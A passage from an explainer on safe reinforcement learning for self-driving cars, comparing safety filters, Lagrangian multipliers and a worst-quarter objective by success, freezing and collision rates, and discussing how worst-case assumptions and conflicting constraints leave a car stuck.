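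The adaptive version of the filter uses five estimates of the return. It relaxes when the estimates have low uncertainty and agree, and tightens otherwise. The underlying policy maximises the average of the worst quarter of returns rather than the overall average. A drive counts as frozen if it times out for lack of progress.

| Method | Success | Frozen | Collision or rule breach |
|---|---|---|---|
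| Ordinary SAC | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% |
| SAC with one multiplier | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% |
| Multiplier that varies with the scene | 64.4% | 22.1% | 13.6% |
| Fixed filter | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% |
| Worst-quarter objective, no filter | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Worst-quarter objective, adaptive filter | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

The single multiplier cut violations by almost 9 percentage points, but frozen drives rose by nearly 10, so the success rate hardly changed. The multiplier that varied with the scene did worse. Its success rate differed by about 16 points between training runs, so this result is only weak evidence against learned situation-awareness.

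A safety device can block driving altogether. Li, Yu and colleagues explain that with the fixed filter, the car avoided collisions by barely moving, so it never gathered the experience it needed to improve. With a second fixed filter, the car froze in 82% of drives. The researchers had chosen that filter's settings to minimize violations, which probably made the freezing worse. A designer who also counted frozen drives might have picked a looser setting.

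Most of the gain in success came before the adaptive filter was added. The filter then roughly halved the violations, but the car froze in a few more drives. The car also tended to freeze when training used only the worst tenth of returns.

In one illustrated case, three crashed vehicles blocked the junction. The car with the adaptive filter braked, drove slowly around them, gave way to a moving vehicle and reached its destination. This is close to what a good driver would do at the parked van, but a single example doesn't show how often the filter succeeds.

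### Assumptions that block the road

The van example shows why worst-case assumptions are hard to set. Suppose passing takes 5 seconds and the car's sensors cover 80 metres of the oncoming lane. If the filter is set for an unseen car arriving at 50 km/h, it requires about 70 metres of clear road and allows the pass, which is dangerous if people speed on that street. If it is set for 72 km/h, it requires 100 metres, so it never allows the pass and the car stays stuck. Safe-distance formulas that assume the hardest possible braking have the same problem.

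A filter that forbids crossing a solid line is more rigid than any penalty, because no reward for arriving can outweigh it. The designer then has to write an exception for blocked lanes into the filter. If the filter instead prevents only collisions, including those with oncoming traffic, the designer can keep the penalty for crossing the line low.

Constraints can also conflict. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) considers a car that must limit its acceleration and braking while keeping a required distance from pedestrians. If someone steps out late, the car can't do both. A policy trained with only the acceleration and braking limit hit more pedestrians than the expert driver it imitated, because it couldn't brake hard enough. The designer therefore has to rank the constraints, much as in a rulebook.

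The designer also has to choose the cost limit, but it is easier to interpret than a penalty, whose meaning depends on the indifference point it creates. For 10-kilometre drives, a limit of one crash in 2,480 drives would match the San Francisco figure of one crash per 24,800 km. However, a car that never moves meets any such limit, so the reward still has to make passing the van worthwhile.
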